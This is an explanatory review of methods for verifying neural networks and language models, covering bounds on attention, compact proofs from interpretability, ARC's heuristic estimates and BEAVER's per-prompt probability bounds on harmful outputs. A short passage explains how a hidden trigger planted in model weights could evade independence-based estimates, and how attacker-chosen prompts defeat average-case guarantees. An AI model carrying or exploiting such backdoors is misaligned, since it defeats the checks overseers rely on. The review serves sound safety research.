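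The verifier needs to bound the product of one number q from a query and one number k from a key, each between −1 and 1. The product is a curved surface, and the verifier needs a plane that never falls below it. Two valid choices are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. When q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1. The second plane also gives −1 there, but the first gives 3. When q is −1 and k is 1, the product is again −1, but the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3.

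Taking the lower of the two planes at every point would be tighter, but the result has a crease, and carrying both planes through many products makes their number grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to treat the crease as a ReLU. For this example the lower plane is

(q − k + 1) − ReLU(2(q − k))

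The verifier can now replace the ReLU with a sloping line and search for the best slope, as in α-CROWN. A slope of 0 gives the first plane, a slope of 1 gives the second, and any slope in between is also valid. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, with 140 tasks for each. Their bounds were tighter than those of the best earlier method on most tasks, but took longer to compute. They still say transformer verification is at "a very early stage".

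A single score adds up many products, so the errors add up too. Suppose each query and key has 64 numbers, and the verifier can establish only that each product lies between −1 and 1. The sum then lies between −64 and 64, and after the usual division by the square root of 64, the score lies between −8 and 8. Softmax applies the exponential function to the scores, so these bounds allow one token to get about nine million (e^16) times as much attention as another, or the reverse.

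Softmax also makes each token's proportion depend on every token's score. Suppose there are two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, each between −1 and 1. The first token's proportion is exp(s₁) divided by exp(s₁) + exp(s₂), which can be at most about 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets an upper limit of about 3.7, even though a proportion can't exceed 1.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removed this error. It proved that if each score can vary independently within its own range, any weighted sum of the proportions reaches its extreme values when every score is at one end of its range. Sorting the tokens by their weights in the sum reduces the number of combinations to check from 2^K to K + 1 for K tokens, so the exact answer takes very little time to compute.

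The bound is the best possible from the separate ranges alone, but those ranges don't record how the scores are related. If two scores always rise and fall together, both proportions stay at one half. Separate ranges also allow one score to rise while the other falls, so the verifier has to allow for proportions anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88.

The experiments show both a real improvement and how quickly it runs out. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into 16 tokens. They counted only images that the model classified correctly. The share that each method could verify fell sharply as the allowed change to each pixel grew:

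| Allowed change ε | CROWN | With the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |

With all ten digits and ε = 0.02, the new method verified only 12.9% of the images, against 3.3% for CROWN. On artificial attention problems, its success rate fell from 18.0% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16, and it verified none of the 1,800 problems with 32 tokens or more. Those problems were simple tests of the softmax bound, so the exact rates do not carry over to real models. But the decline is a concern because language models routinely process thousands of tokens.

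Layer normalisation adds a division. Transformers use it to keep values at a steady scale: they subtract the average of a list of numbers and divide by the list's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the numbers are. With a list of only two numbers, the larger becomes 1 and the smaller becomes −1, however close together they were. If both can vary between −0.01 and 0.01, a tiny change can swap the results. A verifier that bounds the divisor separately finds that it may be almost zero, which makes the limits on the result enormous. (Real models add a small constant to prevent division by zero, but the limits can still be very loose.)

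### The case for further growth

The developers' best argument is that their tool, α,β-CROWN, has won the field's yearly competition, VNN-COMP, every time since 2021. The University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* dates the start of work on the tool to 2020. Much of its progress came from moving the computation to graphics processors (GPUs), which can compute bounds for many cases at the same time.

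*Beta-CROWN* compares the β-CROWN verifier with other tools on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier. An older branch-and-bound tool built on linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per property in an average of 2,368 seconds, or about one case every two seconds. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property in an average of 118 seconds, or nearly 1,800 a second. With a limit of one hour per property, the older tool ran out of time on 36% of the properties, a mixed-integer solver on 68%, and β-CROWN on 3%. Wang and colleagues took the competing tools' times from earlier publications, so different hardware may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

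Fast, rough bounds with many splits can verify more images than much tighter bounds. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with a method based on semidefinite programming, which usually gives very tight bounds but needed more than 20 hours per image. On one digit classifier, the semidefinite method verified 43.4% of the images, while β-CROWN verified 70.5% at about 21 seconds each.

In the worst case, though, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so a verifier that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more unstable neurons. Large gains have to come from needing fewer splits, and verifiers have improved at this too. When β-CROWN tested a few promising neurons before choosing which to split, instead of relying on a quick estimate, the average number of cases for the same small classifier fell from about 510,000 to 208,000. For a deeper classifier, it fell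 from 205 to 41.

More recently, the α,β-CROWN team added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a case it has already settled and uses the rest to tighten the limits on the neurons' values. The team says in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the method cut both problem size and running time by more than half in one application, which was proving that neural network controllers are stable. α,β-CROWN can now also branch on functions other than ReLU, which it needs to do for transformers.

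Some other tools handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees. Ladner and colleagues report that two verifiers from Vanderbilt University include a statistical method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. These may be useful, but they are not proofs that cover every input.

AI systems may also help people write verifiers faster. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built one called vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. It came second of 13 tools in the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, with 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which had been in development for six years. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

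This is impressive, and it lets a small team attempt more. If AI systems keep improving, researchers could try many more combinations of bounds, splits and cuts than they could write by hand. An AI-written verifier may contain mistakes that nobody has looked for, but these would matter less if the verifier produced proofs that a simpler program could check. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

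However, vibecheck's developers had expert knowledge of the field, and they list mostly familiar methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes. They describe only its GPU-based branch and bound as "maybe new". So vibecheck is strong evidence that AI can reduce the work of building a verifier, but much weaker evidence that AI can find the tighter bounds for attention needed to verify a language model.

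## The view that a network must be understood before it can be proved safe

Most verifiers use methods based on a network's architecture and don't need an explanation of how the network reaches its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead worked out how a small transformer computes its answers, then used that explanation to shorten a proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for such explanations in a network's weights.

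The explanation serves the same purpose as the invariants in the seL4 proof, but Gross and colleagues had to recover it from the finished network.

Their theorems all have the form "over all possible inputs, this network's accuracy is at least b." Each proof combines a program that reads the weights and calculates b with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. Because the argument covers any weights, a wrong explanation of how the network works can make b too low to be useful, but it can't make the theorem false.

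Running the program on the actual weights completes the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations is a fair measure of the proof's length. A program that always returns zero is very short and proves nothing of interest. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A compact proof is much shorter than that but still gives a b close to the true accuracy. The team proposed judging explanations by proof length and b, since a better explanation should give a higher b for the same amount of computation.

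### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks in the experiment had to output the largest of K numbers. In the main version, K was 4 and the vocabulary was the 64 integers from 0 to 63, so a brute-force proof requires checking 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. The team chose K = 4 because it was the largest K for which brute force was feasible for them.

They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed. Each network had only 8,320 weights, with one single-head attention layer and no feed-forward step or layer normalisation. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

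Such a network has three routes from input to output. The QK circuit ("query" and "key") sets how much attention each number gets. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the attended numbers contribute to the answer. The direct path skips attention and depends only on the last number in the list.

Gross and colleagues found that the QK circuit gives more attention to larger numbers and the OV circuit copies them to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which softmax turns into 3.4 times as much attention. If the list is 12, 50, 47, 30, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47, and the other two get practically none. Even for 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 gets just over half of the attention. The direct path and the order of the list have almost no effect. When the team deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position,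 average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### How the explanation shortens the proof

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 30 and 10. A mixture of 30 and 10 should not interfere with the network's answer more than the worse of the two would alone. Gross and colleagues proved a version of this for all transformers of this type. A proof that the network is right on a list only has to check simpler lists that keep the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from the original.

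The proof then has to cover only three numbers at a time, however long the list is, so the work scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Since order hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst order with little loss in the accuracy it guarantees. It can also multiply out the matrices for each route once instead of repeating this for every input. This "cubic" proof needs about 34 million operations, compared with 141 trillion for brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

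The saving is much larger for longer lists. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4%.

Shortening the proof further means not considering all three numbers together, which requires using the circuit that picks the largest token. A number that is 5 below the largest gets only about 1/480 as much attention, so what the OV circuit copies from it has very little effect. The proof can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst contribution any of them could make.

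These separate worst cases can make a bound less accurate, as happens with interval bounds. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y and another contributes −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is 0 or 0.1. Their sum is z, which is never below 0. But minimizing each part separately gives 0 at y = 0 and −10 at y = 1, so the lower bound on the sum is −10.

The team fixed this by averaging the second part over z, which gives −10y + 0.05, and adding that to the first part. The y terms cancel, leaving 0.05. The rest of the second part is at least −0.05, so the total is at least 0, and this bound is exact. The method works when one part barely depends on z, and the explanation of the network shows where that happens. It raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

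Some strategies also simplify the table of attention scores, which has one entry for each pair of numbers. In nearly all of the table, the score depends only on the number receiving the attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a proof can use it and bound the rest.

The team tried 102 strategies in all: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

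| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Single pattern for attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Single pattern, with a cheaper bound on the rest | 2 million | 31.6% |

The 95.3% guarantee leaves open whether the network fails on any of the other 4.7% of inputs, which amount to nearly 800,000 lists. If one wrong answer could be disastrous, a safety case needs a stronger property than an average over all inputs. Still, the result covers the whole input space, unlike local robustness proofs.

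The experiment supports the link between explanation and proof. Brute force treats each of the 64 output scores for every input as a separate fact, about a billion in all. The cubic proof leaves only about 16,000 numbers unexplained. Proofs of the same length also tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely. The OV circuit remained a weak point because the team found no efficient way to bound it without multiplying out its matrices. Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

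### Structureless error

An explanation never matches trained weights exactly, so the proof has to bound the effect of the small errors that remain. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless error" because the errors have no known pattern that would show how they combine.

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are effectively random, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is usually around 1 or −1. But if all the signs agreed, the sum would be 100 or −100. A proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for either extreme. Adding up the terms would give the exact sum, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that work.

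This happened in the Max-of-K networks. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the single pattern fits their product well. To save more work, the team approximated the matrices before multiplying them, then assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give figures for one error term. Its exact value was about 1.8. A partly simplified calculation gave an upper limit of 5.7, and bounding the error at every step gave 97, which was too large for the proof to guarantee a useful level of accuracy.

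All this happened within a single layer. For deeper networks, the slides list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small in practice, or at least none a person could read. If they are right, better interpretability would not be enough, because there would be nothing to interpret in the errors that spoil the proof.

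One response is to change the network. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross counts randomness among the biggest problems to solve and describes projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists one such project as forthcoming, a paper by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, in the hope of scaling up compact proofs. With this approach, the proofs no longer apply to the weights that unconstrained training produced.

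### From lists of numbers to permutations

Compact proofs have been more successful as a test of explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks whose task is to find the single permutation that results from applying two permutations of five objects one after the other. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to check.

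Earlier researchers had given two conflicting explanations of how such networks work. One was that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them, and the other was that its neurons respond to particular subsets of permutations, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found structure that these researchers had missed. The network's weights contain small sets of vectors, and applying a permutation to such a set only rearranges its vectors.

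This symmetry makes a short proof possible. The proof constructs an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, the right answer in this network leads the best wrong answer by the same margin for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. The real network must also be right wherever the difference is too small to overturn the lead.

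The team trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The team inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did not follow the explanation. In some, for example, a vector that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied. The older coset explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of zero for every network.

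This is good evidence that the method can expose gaps in an explanation. A low bound alone is weaker evidence, because the proof may have used needlessly pessimistic estimates, as Wu and colleagues point out. The same training procedure on the same task also produced some networks that fit the explanation and others that did not. This is a warning for safety work, because an explanation of one network may not apply to another trained the same way.

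Language models also contain feed-forward layers, which the Max-of-K networks lacked. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues (2024) studied ReLU layers in networks trained on modular (clock-face) arithmetic and found that the neurons together approximate an integral, much as thin strips approximate the area under a curve. They could then bound the error of the approximation instead of examining every combination of active and inactive neurons, which gave limits on the network's error in linear time.

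The tasks became more varied, but the networks stayed tiny. The largest Max-of-K version, with a vocabulary of 128 and lists of ten numbers, has about 12,600 weights. A language model with ten billion weights is nearly 800,000 times larger and has dozens of layers instead of one. It also has to do many things that are harder to describe precisely than finding the largest number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

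### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, does not expect proofs to reach large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that proof is too strict a standard for such networks, because a proof must account for every way their parts might interact, including ways that do not affect their behaviour. ARC adds that proving a lack of structure is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, almost everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

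ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, also called a heuristic argument. It treats quantities as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them, and it gives a best estimate instead of a bound. The estimate changes if someone later finds more structure.

The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) illustrates this. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to know how often f(x) exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs 0.25 on average. If we assume the neurons are independent and their sum follows a bell curve, the estimate is 1.4%. Once we account for one neuron always being off when the other is on, the sum varies less and the estimate falls to about 0.03%. The true answer is zero, since f(x) never exceeds 1.

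ARC applied this approach to the Max-of-K network. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

ARC proposes a measure called surprise accounting for comparing explanations. It adds up how many arbitrary-looking facts an explanation relies on and how surprising the network's behaviour still is given the explanation. It measures both in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss.

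ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, so without any explanation the surprise is 256 bits. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and reduces the total, meaning the explanation's length plus the remaining surprise, to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other, so one of the two must always be true. That explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC expects that for many networks it will not be.

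### What ARC has shown so far

In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal to beating random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why with the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together with probability 10^−18, so a tester would need about 10^18 random inputs to see the catastrophe happen. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

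ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network, that allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling gives in the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the weights are, since only an algorithm has to use it. The proofs by Gross and colleagues, in contrast, depended on people understanding the network.

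By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that were competitive with sampling on several problems with random structure, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The clearest result for neural networks came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, without running any inputs through them (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, 2026).

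The method describes the distribution of values in each layer and calculates how the next layer changes it. The simplest description contains only averages. Better ones add how pairs of neurons vary together, then higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as events became rarer, which matters to ARC because it needs a method that works for rare catastrophes.

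The team also proved that, for small enough errors and a fixed number of layers, the method needs less computing time than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and the method handles depth less well than width.

The main limitation is that these networks, though much larger than the Max-of-K networks, have random weights and have learned nothing. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to use. This is still a conjecture, although ARC reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes how the team moved to random networks after working on more complicated models. ARC has since started a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. Its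 executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

### What an estimate gives up

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the long-term plan of estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then training it until the estimate is acceptably small. If the estimate were reliable, this could be enough. A reliable estimate of one in a trillion would be far stronger evidence of safety than any feasible amount of testing.

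But an estimate can be wrong in either direction. In the two-neuron example, the estimate gave a small probability to something impossible, which is harmless. The opposite error would give a tiny probability to something that happens regularly because of a connection nobody had found. A sound proof can't make that error, since it must cover the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. The theorem of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues doesn't rule the error out, because it limits the average error over random choices of weights, and the estimate for one particular network could still be far off.

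This matters most if somebody has planted a hidden trigger in the weights. An estimator that presumes independence would treat the trigger as absent until someone pointed it out. ARC expects to address this by building the explanation alongside the network during training, so that the explanation includes any such structure as it forms. That could work for a developer who controls the training run, but not for a buyer who receives only the finished weights.

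An estimated probability of failure also depends on how likely each input is. If attackers can choose their own prompts, a failure that is extremely rare among ordinary prompts may happen every time they try. ARC's plan includes a search for the kinds of input on which the model does worst, but the result is only as reliable as that search. A proof about every input in a set holds no matter who chooses the input.

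## The view that proofs should bound what a language model outputs on a given prompt

The smallest set of inputs that a proof can cover is a single prompt. Even then, there is something to prove about a language model, because the program around the network picks tokens at random and the same prompt can get a harmless response once and a harmful one the next time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) describes a verifier that soundly bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable.

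The specification is an oracle, meaning a fixed procedure that decides whether a complete response is acceptable. It can be a list of forbidden strings, a program that scans code for known weaknesses or another neural network, as long as it always gives the same result for the same response. The proof applies only to what the oracle classifies as unacceptable, which may not match what people mean by harm.

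### How BEAVER keeps count

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model begins with "No" with probability 0.8 and then stops with probability 0.75, the response "No" has probability 0.6. In principle, a verifier could list every response, apply the oracle to each and add up the probabilities of the acceptable ones. There are far too many responses to list, so BEAVER lists the most probable ones and tracks how much probability it has not yet accounted for.

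It stores its progress in a token trie, a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token at each branch. Each node is a partial or complete response with a known probability. The nodes where the tree currently ends form the frontier. Some are complete responses that satisfy the oracle, some are complete responses that violate it, and the rest are unresolved. Their probabilities always add up to 1.

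Suppose a prompt asks for someone's private email address, and the oracle rejects any response that contains it. After a few steps, BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and violating ones with a total of 0.1. The remaining 0.3 belongs to responses that begin with "Well". All of these might be acceptable, or none of them, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

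BEAVER now explores what the model writes after "Well". Responses that decline to give the address have a total probability of 0.2, responses that reveal it have a total probability of 0.05, and another 0.05 is still unresolved. The lower bound rises to 0.8 and the upper bound falls to 0.85.

The bounds never loosen as BEAVER runs. When it extends an unfinished response, it divides that response's probability among the continuations, so the unresolved total stays the same. When it applies the oracle to a complete response, that response's probability leaves the unresolved total and either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. A user can therefore stop at any point and still have valid bounds. This is branch and bound again, with the beginnings of responses as the cases instead of the states of neurons.

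### Which response to explore next

BEAVER always picks the most probable unresolved response. If the response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the network once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is complete, BEAVER applies the oracle. The search ends when no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

A response is never more probable than its beginning, so searching in this order cannot miss any response above the tolerance ε. Any method of this kind must extend every unfinished response whose probability exceeds ε, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that their rule extends only those. Their proof also limits the number of runs. The probabilities of all beginnings of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε beginnings of each length can exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 runs,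 however large the vocabulary is.

However, the search can reach its tolerance without answering the user's question. In a small example from *BEAVER*, a model writes a command to list the files in a directory, and the oracle rejects commands that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search stops after eight runs with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91, so the user still can't tell whether at least 90% of responses are acceptable.

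Once a response contains the delete command, no later token can make it acceptable, so BEAVER can reject the whole branch immediately. That saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83, which proves that the model falls short of 90%. Rejecting branches early is sound only for oracles whose violations later text cannot undo.

Real vocabularies contain about 150,000 tokens, so the team also drops the least probable continuations at every step. It adds their probability to the upper bound as if they were all acceptable, which keeps the bounds sound but makes them looser.

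### What BEAVER proved about five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the oracle rejected responses containing any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron company archive. In the secure-code task, models continued C or C++ code from just before a line labeled insecure in a benchmark, and the oracle looked for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, a classifier scored the text. The team used 300 prompts per task, each with a system prompt designed to provoke a violation, and capped responses at 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the other two tasks.

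The team called a prompt safe if BEAVER proved that at least 90% of the probability goes to acceptable responses, risky if it proved that less than 90% does, and open if it proved neither. The table shows the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
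| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verification took about two minutes per prompt for secure code and toxicity, and 3.5 seconds for privacy. Running 32 prompts at once, the team finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or two for the largest model.

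These are proofs about models that people use, and none of the methods in the earlier sections has produced proofs for models this large. They are much better at exposing risk than at establishing safety. For secure code, BEAVER proved only 214 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt safe and left 694 undecided. A combination counts as safe even if up to one response in ten violates the oracle. A stricter threshold would be hard to meet with these settings. On the two longer tasks, the dropped continuations alone accounted for about 2% of the probability, so a typical prompt could not be proved 99% safe.

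The team compared BEAVER with a simpler sound method that samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as sampling did, but only 1.2 times as many secure-code prompts, and the two methods gave almost the same verdicts on privacy. Sampling wastes effort because it keeps drawing the same likely responses. On toxicity, BEAVER probably also gains a lot from rejecting whole branches early, while each sampled response lowers the upper bound by only its own probability.

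A smaller tolerance ε settles more prompts but requires many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of unsettled prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

### Why longer responses are a problem

Even the most likely long response is improbable. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, its most probable 32-token response has a probability of about 0.034. The probability falls below 0.001 at 66 tokens and is about 10^−23 at 500. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would never finish any response of 66 tokens or more, so its lower bound would stay at zero. It could not prove a prompt safe, though it might still prove one risky if violations appeared early in the response.

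Refusals have the same problem in milder form, because a model can phrase them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the toxicity task, 301 of one model's sampled chains ended with a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe after only one of them.

The chains were too long to enumerate, so the team sampled 50 for each of ten prompts and verified only the short answers that followed. For secure code, some chains contained draft code that passed the oracle. Of those chains, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to an answer that BEAVER proved risky. In the cases the team inspected, the draft had stopped before the line where the weakness appears, so these percentages may not show that the models abandoned safe plans.

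The results also depend on how the surrounding program picks tokens. The main experiments used the model's own probabilities unchanged. When Qwen3-4B always picked the most probable token instead, BEAVER left no prompt undecided, and the number of risky toxicity prompts fell from 52 to 31. Neither result applies to the same weights run with a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common.

### Bounds that can only prove a prompt unsafe

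*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but looks only for harmful responses. It takes the average difference between the network's internal values on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses as a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial responses that are fairly probable and close to that direction. If the direction tracks harm poorly, the search finds less, but the bound stays sound because it adds up only the exact probabilities of harmful responses the search has found.

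The method gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. It doesn't add up the probability of harmless responses, so it can't rule out that everything it hasn't explored or flagged is harmful. It can therefore prove that a prompt is unsafe, but not that a prompt is safe.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for the ingredients of an explosive and used an oracle that flagged the names of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling found no violation in about 1,000 generated tokens, so the probability of harm could have been anywhere between 0 and about 5%. Their search proved that this probability is at least 4 × 10^−7. For a 14-billion-parameter model and a similar prompt, the proved lower bound was about 2 × 10^−14.

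Proving that a harmful response is possible matters much less than proving that it is likely, so it is hard to know what to do with a probability like 2 × 10^−14. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without further restrictions every possible text, including every harmful one, has some chance of appearing. The experiments did restrict the model to its 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, which makes the finding less trivial. The search also produces the harmful responses themselves, which a developer can use for further training.

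The method also gave a weak bound where harm was common. When a model with 8 billion parameters answered a prompt about robbing banks, the oracle flagged 8.6% of sampled responses in one setting. Sampling gave a lower bound of 2.4% with 95% confidence, while the method's sound lower bound was only 4 × 10^−9.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, their version proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47. BEAVER was also ahead in the other three comparisons, by smaller margins.

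Some researchers have applied probabilistic model checking, an established way to verify systems that move randomly between states. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from one initial text and keeps only a few of the most probable tokens at each step. Its results hold for this restricted generator, whereas BEAVER accounts for the tokens it drops. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) checks, one input at a time, a small model that plans manufacturing steps. The model made no mistakes on its test set, but the check measured how much probability it still gave to rule-breaking plans that could appear under random sampling.

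### Why billions of parameters are no obstacle

BEAVER runs the network and uses its output probabilities, without analyzing the weights. When the prompt and partial response are fixed, every neuron has a single value, so there are no unstable neurons and nothing to approximate.

Each run takes more computation on a larger network, but a larger network does not necessarily require more runs. In the toxicity task, BEAVER needed an average of 511 runs per prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model and 560 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The number of runs depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses.

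Each proof covers only one prompt. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^517 prompts of 100 tokens, and a proof about one implies nothing about similar prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every prompt up to the chosen length, since the model might fail on any prompt it skipped. To do better, a verifier must use the structure of the weights, and then the model's size matters again.

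BEAVER could, however, check every prompt in a small set. The secure-code prompts came from a collection of 4,096, and at the reported average of 4.7 seconds each, BEAVER could go through the whole collection in under six hours. Without sampling, this would give a proof for every prompt in the collection that the bounds can settle.

### Guarantees from sampled prompts

For larger sets, researchers draw prompts at random and make a statistical claim. A typical specification, from *Lumos* (2025), is that the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99 over a stated distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. The tester draws prompts independently, counts the safe responses and calculates a range that contains the true probability with, for example, 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula for this range, works for any model because it uses only the counts.

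Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two kinds of guarantee by using BEAVER to prove verdicts on sampled prompts, then generalizing statistically to the whole distribution. For Llama-3.3-70B on secure code, BEAVER proved that 155 of the 300 sampled prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 45.9% of the whole distribution is risky. The upper end of the interval, 57.4%, is not an upper bound on the true share, because some of the 120 prompts BEAVER left undecided may also be risky.

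The researchers describe the result as a certificate about the weights themselves, which a developer could publish with a model. That is fair in that the certificate still holds if a user of open weights removes any filters. But it depends heavily on the choice of prompts. For example, all the privacy prompts came from 50 base requests, a single persona and 20 optional extra instructions, so an attacker with a different persona is outside the distribution the certificate covers.

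Ruling out rare failures also takes many prompts. If 300 random prompts all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. At 4.7 seconds each, this would take more than five months on one GPU, even if BEAVER could settle every prompt.

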